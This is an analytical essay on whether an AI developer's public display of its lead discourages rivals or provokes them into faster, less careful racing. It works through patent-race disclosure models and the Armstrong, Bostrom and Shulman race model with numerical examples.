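# Whether publicizing a lead in AI discourages or provokes rivals

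## What it means to publicize a lead, and how a rival can respond

Publicizing a lead in artificial intelligence means deliberately letting rivals know that one's systems are ahead. A company may do this to attract customers or investors. A company or a government may also hope that rivals who see how far behind they are will conclude that they have lost and stop racing. But the publicity could also make rivals work faster or take less care, and it could help them catch up. How rivals respond matters to AI safety researchers because many of them expect developers in a close race to skip precautions, and a failure of a very powerful system could harm everyone.

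In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to release such models at all or keep them for internal use. Suppose managers at one of these companies believe that their internal model is also well ahead of anything their rivals have. Showing what it can do would tell rivals something about the size of the lead, and perhaps something about how to close it, while keeping quiet would leave them guessing. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had published internal measurements of the company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He conceded that they give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry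 outweighed that disadvantage.

Here, the leader is the competitor that is ahead, a laggard is one that is behind, and the gap is the difference in capability between them. The gap between two companies' public products can differ a good deal from the gap between their internal models.

### Four ways to show a lead

A leader can make a claim, give a demonstration, disclose its methods or release the system for use. A laggard learns different things from each.

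A claim is a statement about one's own capability that rivals cannot check. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company did not say which problems, and some mathematicians complained that they had nothing to verify. A laggard learns little about the gap from such a claim, because a company with no lead has the same reason to make it. The laggard also learns almost nothing about how to close the gap.

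Pachocki's figures are close to a claim, though much more precise. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems consistently. OpenAI measured this on a snapshot of its own code, so rivals without that code cannot repeat the test or place their own models on the scale.

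A demonstration gives evidence that a capability exists but doesn't explain how the leader achieved it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI backed up its September claim with a public collection of results from the internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection held 722 manuscripts, drawn from roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Some results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name. Mathematicians had yet to verify many of the results, so part of the collection remained closer to a claim than a demonstration.

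Anthropic has shown unreleased models in the same way. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and included a proof that a computer can check. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had produced with Claude and released as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quoted experts who took the announcement very seriously but had not yet accepted the result.

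With a proof of this kind, a laggard need not take the leader's word that the theorem is true. It still cannot tell how much of the work the humans did or how many attempts failed, but it does learn that the goal is within reach, which matters if it had doubted this. Small details can help too. OpenAI stated that its average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro, and a rival can use that figure to estimate how much computing power a similar effort would need. The help a rival gets from what the leader shows is called spillover.

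Disclosing methods helps others reproduce a capability, and it produces the most spillover. Physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union published major findings on nuclear fission in open journals while a bomb still looked remote. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, when success seemed closer. Published methods can reveal rather little about the present gap between leader and laggard, because a leader may publish only what it has already moved beyond.

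When a company releases a model, rivals can test it themselves. In late November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers at $20 a month. A competitor could subscribe, run the model on its own tasks and compare the results with those of its own models. It could also find weaknesses. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi described a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Rivals can also collect a released model's answers and train their own systems on them. But a released model may understate the company's lead, because its internal models could be further ahead.

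A leader can also do none of these things. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of how AI firms might limit their pace, assumes that rivals can observe internal capabilities only after a delay. It finds that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more attractive to break an understanding to go slowly.

### What a laggard can do

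A laggard that learns of the gap has at least eight possible responses:

- It can quit, and leave the prize to the leader.
- It can carry on unchanged, because it already knew of the gap, does not believe the leader, or earns enough from second place.
- It can try harder, with more money, staff or computing power.
- It can cut safety, by dropping tests and other precautions that slow it down.
- It can change the goal, and compete on something else, such as cheap models instead of the most capable ones.
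- It can steal or copy the leader's work.
- It can attack the leader's project, by sabotage or by military force.
- It can seek an agreement that limits what both sides do.

A laggard is discouraged if learning of the gap causes it to reduce its effort or quit, and provoked if learning of the gap causes it to increase its effort or accept more danger. If a company had already planned to double its budget, the increase does not count as provocation. Quitting is discouragement, while trying harder, cutting safety and attacking are forms of provocation. Theft and a change of goal can be either. A laggard that steals a model may spend less on its own research, for instance, and one that changes its goal may spend more on the new contest than it ever spent on the old one.

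The most extreme response is an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival would then have reason to spy on the project, or to strike its data centres and chip factories before the work was complete. They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, if it can keep the project secret, or if its adversaries believe they can still win. A convincing display of a large lead undermines all three conditions. The argument depends heavily on the military assumption, which Katzke and Futerman adopt from advocates of racing and do not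 defend.

An agreement lowers the laggard's effort, as quitting does, but the laggard gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition over risky technology, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange.

A laggard can also try less hard and become more dangerous. In an invented example, a laggard initially has a 40 percent chance of completing a powerful system, and the system would cause a disaster one time in twenty. The laggard therefore contributes a 2 percent chance of disaster. After the leader publicizes its lead, the laggard halves its budget, so its chance of completing the system falls to 20 percent. It also abandons most of its testing, so the system would now cause a disaster one time in four. The laggard now contributes a 5 percent chance of disaster. Whether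 the overall danger rises also depends on the leader, which may use the extra time for more testing if it sees its rival slow down.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the idea that a lagging competitor is tempted to gamble, but it is weaker evidence of how far a real company would go, with customers and regulators to answer to.

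### Speed, safety and the prize for being first

The temptation comes from a trade-off between speed and safety. Testing takes time, and researchers who study a model's failures are not making it more capable. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race based on this trade-off. Each team chooses a safety level, the probability that the technology works without disaster, and a higher level slows the team down.

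A prize for being first gives teams more reason to put speed ahead of safety. If second place were worth as much as first, a team that skipped its tests would run a risk for no gain. The more a team stands to lose by coming second, the more it gains from each week it saves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the resulting underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism in the economics of races. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

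The strength of the temptation depends partly on enmity. In the race models, enmity is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely. It runs from 0, where the competitor does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Two companies on friendly terms can still have high enmity if the one that comes second will go bankrupt. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

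Decisiveness is how likely the better-performing competitor is to win. When decisiveness is low, luck matters, and a competitor that is behind may make the crucial discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search through a wide range of ideas to find one that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. When decisiveness is high, a small advantage in speed can settle the race, so a competitor gains more by cutting safety.

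Competitors in a race may have private information, where each knows only its own capability, or public information, where each knows everyone's. The difference can shape the whole race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A leader's display moves a race only part of the way towards public information, because the laggards learn about the leader but the leader learns nothing new about them. Learning more can also make a race less safe. In some race models, competitors who discover that they are close together may cut back on safety to get ahead. This is an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information becoming known.

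### The two theses

According to the discouragement thesis, a laggard that sees a large gap will expect to lose and stop spending on the race. Its withdrawal removes one source of danger and relieves the pressure on the leader, who can then be more careful. Economic models of research races from the 1980s already included laggards who become discouraged as a rival pulls ahead. On this view, secrecy is wasteful and possibly dangerous, because it keeps laggards spending and cutting corners in a contest they would abandon if they knew how far behind they were.

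The provocation thesis predicts the opposite reaction to the same display. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a general pattern in which competitors' announcements of breakthroughs put pressure on other developers to respond quickly with their own releases, often by cutting short planned safety evaluations. A laggard also learns from a display that the capability is possible, which can persuade its investors or its government to fund an attempt. If second place seems intolerable, even a large gap may become a reason for an emergency effort.

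Both theses describe reactions that a reasonable laggard could have. Which of them fits a given case depends on facts about the race:

| | Favours discouragement | Favours provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | The laggard cannot close it before the leader finishes | More effort or fewer tests could close it |
| The laggard's earlier belief | It thought that it was level with the leader | It thought that the capability was out of reach for everyone, or that it was further behind |
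| Enmity | Low: a safe win by the leader is tolerable | High: a safe win by the leader is nearly as bad as a disaster |
| Spillover | The display gives little help | The display shows which approach works |

High decisiveness can either discourage a rival or provoke it, depending on how far behind the rival is. A laggard far behind has little reason to continue, but one close behind has a strong reason to cut back on safety. When decisiveness is low, even a distant laggard may stay in the race and hope for luck, though it gains less by taking risks.

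Evidence for discouragement would include laggards cancelling projects or cutting their research budgets soon after a rival publicizes its lead, with no earlier sign that they would. Evidence for provocation would include emergency funding, earlier release dates and shorter safety evaluations. Provocation is probably easier to find in the public record, because a company that speeds up after a rival's announcement has good reason to tell its investors, while one that gives up may stop mentioning the project.

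## The argument that showing a lead makes rivals quit

A leader that expects a display to end the race relies on six premises:

1. The rival underrates the gap.
2. The rival will believe the display.
3. The rival cannot close the gap in time.
4. Second place is not worth the cost of staying in the race.
5. The display does not help the rival catch up.
6. Quitting suits the rival better than a gamble.

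Showing a lead gives rivals no new reason to quit if they already know the size of the gap, and it gives them a new reason to continue if it teaches them how to close it. Some of the premises can make up for weakness in others. For example, a little help does not matter much to a rival that is ten years behind. But the argument needs all six premises to be at least roughly true.

### Who makes the argument about AI

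The best-known version comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a commanding lead in the race to superintelligence. Once it was clear they would win, they should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The adversaries would stop competing and accept rules against the spread of the technology. In return, the winners would leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner expected the adversaries to accept because they would know they could not win. He also urged American laboratories to protect their models and methods from spies, so he wanted rivals to see the lead without learning how to match it.

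In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for tighter limits on chip sales to China. He thought even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems.

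Neither writer expects publicity alone to make a rival quit. The limits on chips are meant to stop the rival from closing the gap, and the offer of a deal is meant to make losing tolerable. A company that publishes an impressive result and hopes its competitors will give up lacks both.

A different case for visible progress concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether a fast race towards AGI would be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. When states cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst and build up their own forces, which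 alarms the rival. AI makes this worse because progress sits in data, private code and computing clusters rather than in missiles that can be counted. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps therefore prefers quick development, with enough published tests and information about computing power for governments and companies to follow one another's progress. She expects this to reduce miscalculations, but does not claim that it would make laggards quit. She concedes that a state that shows its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage.

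Her argument works best when a rival's actual progress is less frightening than the rumours about it. If the rival really is about to win, a clear view of its progress could cause the crisis she wants to prevent. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A state might attack first because it feared that an enemy would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, even if that fear was mistaken. Showing that state the enemy's real capabilities could calm it, but boasting could confirm its fears.

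### Whether the rival underrates the gap and believes the display

Legal scholars and economists had made this argument about companies much earlier. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) asks why a firm that leads a patent race might publish some of its results early. Publication can help rivals, and it can also narrow the firm's own patent, because examiners compare an application with what the public already knows. But it can still benefit the firm if it leads laggards to quit, either by making the patent less valuable to everyone or by showing them how far behind they are.

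In one of their invented examples, two firms must each spend 35 to stay in the race for a patent worth 100. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the laggard has 20 percent. But the laggard knows too little about the leader and puts its own chance at 60 percent, so it expects to earn 60 by spending 35 and stays in. Then the leader publishes, which raises the laggard's true chance to 30 percent and lowers the value of the patent to 85. But the laggard now also knows its true chance, and it quits because 30 percent of 85 is about 26, less than the 35 it would have to spend. The leader now has the race to itself and can expect 50 after costs, compared with 45 before.

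In a second example, the laggard correctly estimates that it has a 40 percent chance of winning a patent worth 100. Publication raises that chance to 45 percent but cuts the patent's value to 70. The expected return falls from 40 to 31.5, which is less than the cost of 35, so the laggard quits only because the patent is worth less.

AI developers seldom race for a single patent, so this second mechanism mostly does not apply to them. Without the fall in value, the laggard with a 45 percent chance would expect 45 in return for spending 35 and would stay, and the leader would have helped it without gaining anything. The first example still holds, since 30 percent of 100 is less than 35. When there is no patent to spoil, the case for displaying a lead depends on the laggard having been too optimistic.

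A laggard can also be too pessimistic. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 20 percent and is about to quit, but its true chance is 40 percent. Seeing the real gap would then keep it in the race. In AI, a laggard is more likely to make a large error in either direction about models the leader hasn't released.

A rival may also not be racing at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no state is certain to race, and that each is much less likely to do so if its opponent holds back. It also argues that no real race was under way at the time, since governments invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. If a rival is not racing, showing it a lead cannot make it quit and might persuade it to start.

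Announcing a lead can make a rival quit only if the rival believes the announcement. Software companies have often announced products long before they could sell them. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) cites a survey of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60 percent reached the market at least six months after the announcement, and 22 percent at least a year after. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. If rivals expect such bluffs, they have reason to discount even a true announcement. The formal models avoid this problem by assuming that a firm can disclose only the truth.

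### Whether being first settles anything

A rival that believes it is far behind will give up only if it also thinks that catching up later would be useless. In a patent race, catching up later is often useless because the winner can legally exclude everyone else. Even there, the result may stay open until late in the race. The 1980s models of discouraged laggards that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites also cover leapfrogging, where the firm behind jumps ahead.

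The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that reaching AGI first would not end the race. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes that the United States gets there a year or two before China and demonstrates its system publicly. China's leader, Xi Jinping, realises his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China sets out to build its own AGI within about a year. By then China knows that AGI is possible and has a better idea of how to build it, and it can imitate or steal the American system. Gwern thinks the United States is quite likely to win, since it is "easy to win a race when only one side is racing", but he asks what it would do with a year's lead.

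He considers whether the winner could sabotage the Chinese projects by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes, share the technology to buy China off, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival systems appear. He doubts that the advocates of racing have chosen any of these options, or that their governments would carry out the choice. He draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its success made other countries, especially the Soviet Union, want their own bomb.

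Amodei's claim that AI can speed up AI research is the most direct reply. If a lead of one year grows to two and then five, the rival's emergency effort comes too late. Gwern's scenario assumes that the gap stays about the same size, and Amodei says only that it could grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the same uncertainty, whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, as a key issue. Aschenbrenner's deal is another reply, because it gives the winner a way to use its one-year lead. But China would have to accept the deal before its own programme made the deal unnecessary.

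### Whether second place is worth the cost

In Lichtman and colleagues' examples, the laggard stays if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its costs. With costs of 35 and a prize of 100, it needs a chance of at least 35 percent. If the prize is worth 1,000, a chance of 3.5 percent is enough. People racing for AGI tend to believe the prize is enormous, and a laggard that shares this belief should stay in the race even if its chance of winning is small.

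The runner-up in these examples gets nothing, or only a small side market. But a company that builds the second-best AI model can still sell it, especially if it is cheaper. A government may want a capable AI system of its own for defence, even if someone else had one first. The more second place is worth, the less likely showing a rival that it will come second is to make it quit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines how doubt about the technology affects two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can either race to superintelligence or pause. When both are confident that superintelligence is possible, and neither is averse enough to catastrophe, the frontrunner becomes self-confident and the laggard becomes "desperate". Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure that a sprint could succeed. A pause is also easier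 to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. A leader that demonstrates an impressive system therefore risks removing a doubt about the technology that was holding its rival back.

These results point to a tension in the quitting argument. If the first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive and permanent advantage, a laggard that cannot win has no reason to keep racing, but it has good reason to fear losing and may do almost anything to prevent it. If coming first brings only a modest advantage, the laggard can tolerate losing, but it can also keep working and catch up. Aschenbrenner and Amodei try to resolve this tension with a promise that the winner will gain everything and then share it. The laggard must still find that promise reliable, even though it will soon be unable to enforce it.

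### Whether the display helps the rival

Gill models the conflict between discouraging a rival and helping it. Two firms each go through a research stage and then, if they continue, a development stage. Research gives each firm an interim result, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how promising its work is. The leader gets its result first, then decides whether to pay for development and whether to disclose the result, which costs very little. The follower sees any disclosure but not whether the leader is continuing. It then gets its own result and decides whether to continue.

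A firm that pays the development cost, *c*, always produces something to sell. With an interim result of *x*, its product has an average value of (1 + *x*)/2. If both firms finish, competition reduces the value of each product to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be, so a low α means fierce competition. A follower that faces an active leader therefore earns α(1 + *x*)/2 on average and pays *c*. It should continue only if

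*x* ≥ 2*c*/α − 1.

If the leader has given up, the follower keeps the full value of its product and needs only *x* ≥ 2*c* − 1, a lower threshold. A leader that had given up would not disclose anything, so the follower learns from disclosure that it will face competition. This raises the threshold and discourages the follower. Disclosure also helps the follower if the leader's result is better, because the follower then closes a fraction *s* of the difference, where *s* is the level of spillover.

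Take a cost of 0.4 and an α of 0.6. The hurdle against an active leader is 0.8/0.6 − 1, or about 0.33. A follower whose own result is 0.2 falls short and quits if it knows that the leader is continuing. With a spillover of 0.5, what it does after a disclosure depends on how good the leader's result is:

| What the follower learns | Its result afterwards | Average profit from continuing | Its choice |
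|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has given up | 0.20 | +0.20 | Continues |
| The leader is continuing, with no details | 0.20 | −0.04 | Quits |
| The leader is continuing with a result of 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.01 | Quits |
| The leader is continuing with a result of 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.07 | Continues |

The more impressive disclosure keeps the follower in the race because the follower can learn more from it. Any disclosed result above about 0.47 would be enough to keep this follower in.

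The table shows only the follower's choice, not the full equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is its best response to the other's. In the full model, the leader must decide without knowing the follower's result, and the follower also draws conclusions when it hears nothing. With the same numbers, Gill's formulas imply that a leader abandons the project if its result is below about 0.09, continues and discloses if it is between 0.09 and about 0.45, and continues in secret if it is higher. A follower that hears nothing has to allow for a strong leader hiding its results, so it continues only if its own result is at least about 0.22. The follower at 0.2 would therefore quit if a leader at 0.9 kept quiet, but stay if that leader disclosed its result.

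Gill finds four cases, which depend on the cost of development and the strength of competition:

| Case | Conditions | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Low cost, competition not too strong | 2*c* ≤ α | Always continues, in secret | Always continues |
| (b) Medium cost, weak competition | *c* between α/2 and α; α above 1/2 | Abandons poor results, discloses middling ones, and keeps very good ones secret unless spillover is low | After disclosure, continues only if its improved result clears 2*c*/α − 1; after silence, the hurdle is lower |
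| (c) Medium cost, strong competition | *c* above α/2 and at most 1/2; α at most 1/2 | Always continues, in secret | Assumes that the leader is continuing, and quits if its own result is below 2*c*/α − 1 |
| (d) High cost, competition not too weak | *c* at least α and above 1/2 | Continues only with good results, and discloses them | Always quits after a disclosure |

Disclosure reliably makes the follower quit only in case (d), where development costs so much that no follower could profit against an active leader, however much help it got. In case (a) nothing can make the follower quit. In case (c) the leader gains nothing by disclosing because the follower is already so cautious. More than half of all possible followers quit if *c* is above three-quarters of α, and all of them quit if *c* is at least α. When α is at most 1/2, case (d) also has an equilibrium in which the leader never discloses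 and every follower still quits.

The model supports the quitting argument less than it may seem to. In it, a firm that comes second still has a product to sell, so nobody wins or loses a race. The follower leaves because it learns that the leader is committed to the project, not that the leader is far ahead. Gill shows that if the follower is already certain of that commitment, disclosure can never deter it and may encourage it. The leading AI companies raise and spend so much money that there is little doubt they mean to continue. Their rivals may therefore learn little from a display of the lead except how to do better.

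One of Gill's own examples is Boeing, which announced a new airliner in 2003, about five years before it was due to enter service. Boeing described the announcement as a sign of its commitment and later published details of the airliner's materials and wing. Its main competitor, Airbus, stayed in the market and later launched the A350, a rival airliner also built largely from composite materials.

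### What announced patents show

A rival can also learn about its own prospects from a leader's success. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) model this in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, using firms that announce patent applications. An application normally stays secret for 18 months, but the firm can reveal earlier that it has applied. In the model, the announcement shows that a new technology exists but not how it works, so it is close to a pure demonstration. A follower then decides whether to spend money on its own version.

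The follower's decision depends on how strongly the two firms' chances of success are linked. If the link is weak, the follower learns from the announcement mainly that it would have to compete with an advanced rival, and perhaps infringe that rival's patent, which can deter it. If the link is strong, the follower also learns that its own research is likely to work, and may start to invest as a result. Angenendt and Ganglmair measure the link on a scale from 0 to 1. With the values they use to illustrate the model, an announcement deters the follower when the link is below about 0.64, changes nothing between 0.64 and 0.78, and leads to new research above 0.78.

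Angenendt and Ganglmair tested the model's predictions about leaders on American press releases from 2015 to 2021. A database search produced about 30,000 documents, of which 1,797 were announcements of pending patents by the firms that had applied for them. They matched these to industries and estimated how the firms in each industry compete. In some industries, a firm tends to cut back when a rival becomes stronger, as when companies compete over how much to produce. In others, it responds to a rival's aggression by competing more aggressively itself, as in a price war. They expected more announcements in industries where rivals cut back.

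The data are consistent with this, though the raw difference is small. At least one firm had announced a pending patent in 35 percent of the industries where rivals cut back (56 of 159), compared with 30 percent of those where rivals fight (45 of 151). The relationship became clearer after Angenendt and Ganglmair allowed for the share of very small firms, which often announce patents to attract investors. Announcements were also rarer in industries where firms sell similar products. They used product similarity as a proxy for the link between firms' chances of success, reasoning that firms with similar products face similar technical problems.

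The study records which leaders announce, but not how their followers respond. Its results are consistent with the idea that firms announce when they expect to discourage a rival and stay quiet when they expect to encourage one, but they do not show that any follower abandoned a project. Lichtman and colleagues noted a related problem in 2000. Firms publish results all the time, but often for publicity or to please their researchers, so a publication is poor evidence that a firm is trying to drive rivals out.

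In AI, competitors' chances of success are probably strongly linked. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes that the leading developers have converged on the same method. They train large neural networks with a great deal of data and computing power, then improve them by trial and error on harder and harder problems. When one developer succeeds this way, the others have reason to expect that they can too. This would put AI near the end of the scale where an announcement spurs rivals on. AI companies still announce their successes constantly, probably for the sake of customers and investors.

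Rivals can learn even more when a leader reveals its solution as well as its success. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how records are broken in science and technology. When participants can see the best solution so far, they can adopt it and try small improvements to each part, so new records should come faster than when the leader hides its work. The study tests this partly on contests with both an open phase and a phase without disclosure. This effect applies to disclosing methods rather than giving demonstrations.

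A leader might reduce the spillover by choosing its audience. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a leader who wants to show rivals how far behind they are can do so in private. A private demonstration is just as useful a signal as a public one, and the leader needs to go public only if it does not know who its rivals are. An AI developer knows its main rivals, so a public display is hard to justify by its effect on them alone.

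### Whether quitting beats a gamble

In both patent-race models, the laggard can only keep spending or quit. An AI developer can also raise its chance of winning by shortening its tests and accepting more danger. If it has just learned that it is losing, it may prefer that gamble to either option in the models.

Aschenbrenner proposed offering adversaries a deal partly to avoid a last-ditch military attempt to stop the winner. This makes the timing difficult, because a leader that shows its lead before it has an offer ready leaves the laggard no option except to surrender or gamble on stopping it. The leader also has to show enough to convince the laggard that it will lose, but only once the laggard has too little time to prevent that.

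Quitting is also less final for a country than for the firms in these models. Gill's follower makes one irreversible decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh of a two-firm race in which stopping is also irreversible. But a government that shelves an AI programme keeps its scientists and much of its computing power, so it can start again if the leader has a setback or someone publishes the method it lacked.

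## Models in which knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Publicizing a lead can change how carefully competitors work, even if it makes none of them quit. Later studies of this effect build on *Racing to the precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues issued as a technical report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. The teams in their model decide only how much safety to give up for speed. They cannot quit, spend more money or copy one another, so the model cannot show whether a rival would try harder. It does show how the teams' care, and with it the overall danger, depends on what they know.

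In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. This is an argument against publicity, though it applies less widely than the paper's abstract suggests. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this effect as one of several information hazards in AI races. The hazard differs from spillover because what a team learns does not help it build anything.

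### How the race works

Each team starts with a random capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect the danger, because their systems never run.

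The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all its precautions adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, one point is small compared with the usual differences in capability. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little over half of its safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that valuing a disaster at 0 for everyone means it hurts winners and losers alike. If *s* is the chance that the winner avoids disaster, a team can expect *s* from winning and (1 − *e*)*s* from losing to an equally careful rival. Winning is therefore worth an extra *es*, which the teams weigh against the danger they create by cutting safety.

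### What the teams do when they know nothing, something or everything

Take two teams, neither of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is worth *es* × ε/µ. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

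*s* = µ/(2*e*),

or 1 if that is smaller. With *n* teams the 2 becomes *n*.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. A team's chance of winning is *x*/µ, since the more capable team wins in equilibrium. A cut of ε in safety therefore costs a strong team more than a weak one, because the strong team will probably have to live with the result. The equilibrium rule for two teams is

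*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*),

again with a cap of 1. To check it, suppose that the rival follows the rule. Its score then rises by *e*/(1 + *e*) for each extra unit of capability, so a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals up to ε(1 + *e*)/*e* more capable than those it could already beat. This adds ε(1 + *e*)/(*e*µ) to its chance of winning. Multiplied by the gain of *es*, that comes to ε*s*(1 + *e*)/µ, which equals the cost, ε*x*/µ, exactly when *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).

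When everyone's capability is public, the leader no longer needs to guess. It can look at the gap and work out how careful it can afford to be. Say it chooses a safety level of *s*. The laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* minus the gap, and would then expect about *s* − gap. If the laggard stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

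(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − gap, which means *s* ≤ gap/*e*.

The leader's safety level is gap/*e*, where *e* is enmity, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*. If the leader were more careful, the laggard would jump ahead, and if it were less careful, it would add danger without improving its chance of winning, which is already certain. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. The laggard is less careful than the leader but loses.

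### The average danger

To compare the three conditions, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk of disaster over all the capabilities that chance might assign. For two teams with enmity at 1, their formulas give:

| Maximum capability, µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
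| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The row for µ = 1.5 is easy to check. With no information, safety is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the risk is 0.25. With private information, the winner is the more capable of the two teams, whose capability averages two-thirds of µ, or 1. Its safety averages half of that, so the risk is 0.50. With public information, the average depends on how often each gap occurs, and small gaps are more common than large ones. When µ is at least *e*, the result for two teams is

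average risk = *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²),

which here is 0.667 − 0.148, or about 0.52.

In this row, nearly all the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves, which doubles the risk from 0.25 to 0.50. Learning about each other adds only another 0.02, and that is the only increase a leader can affect by publicizing its lead. AI companies test their own models, so the safest column, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, stopped describing them long ago. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could still argue that AI researchers were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

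Moving from private to public information raises risk by a larger factor when capability counts for more. At µ = 5, public information more than triples the average risk. With private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the leader is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. The chance of a close race also falls as µ grows, but much more slowly. In a two-team race, public information increases average risk the most at a µ of about 3.3, by about 15 percentage points.

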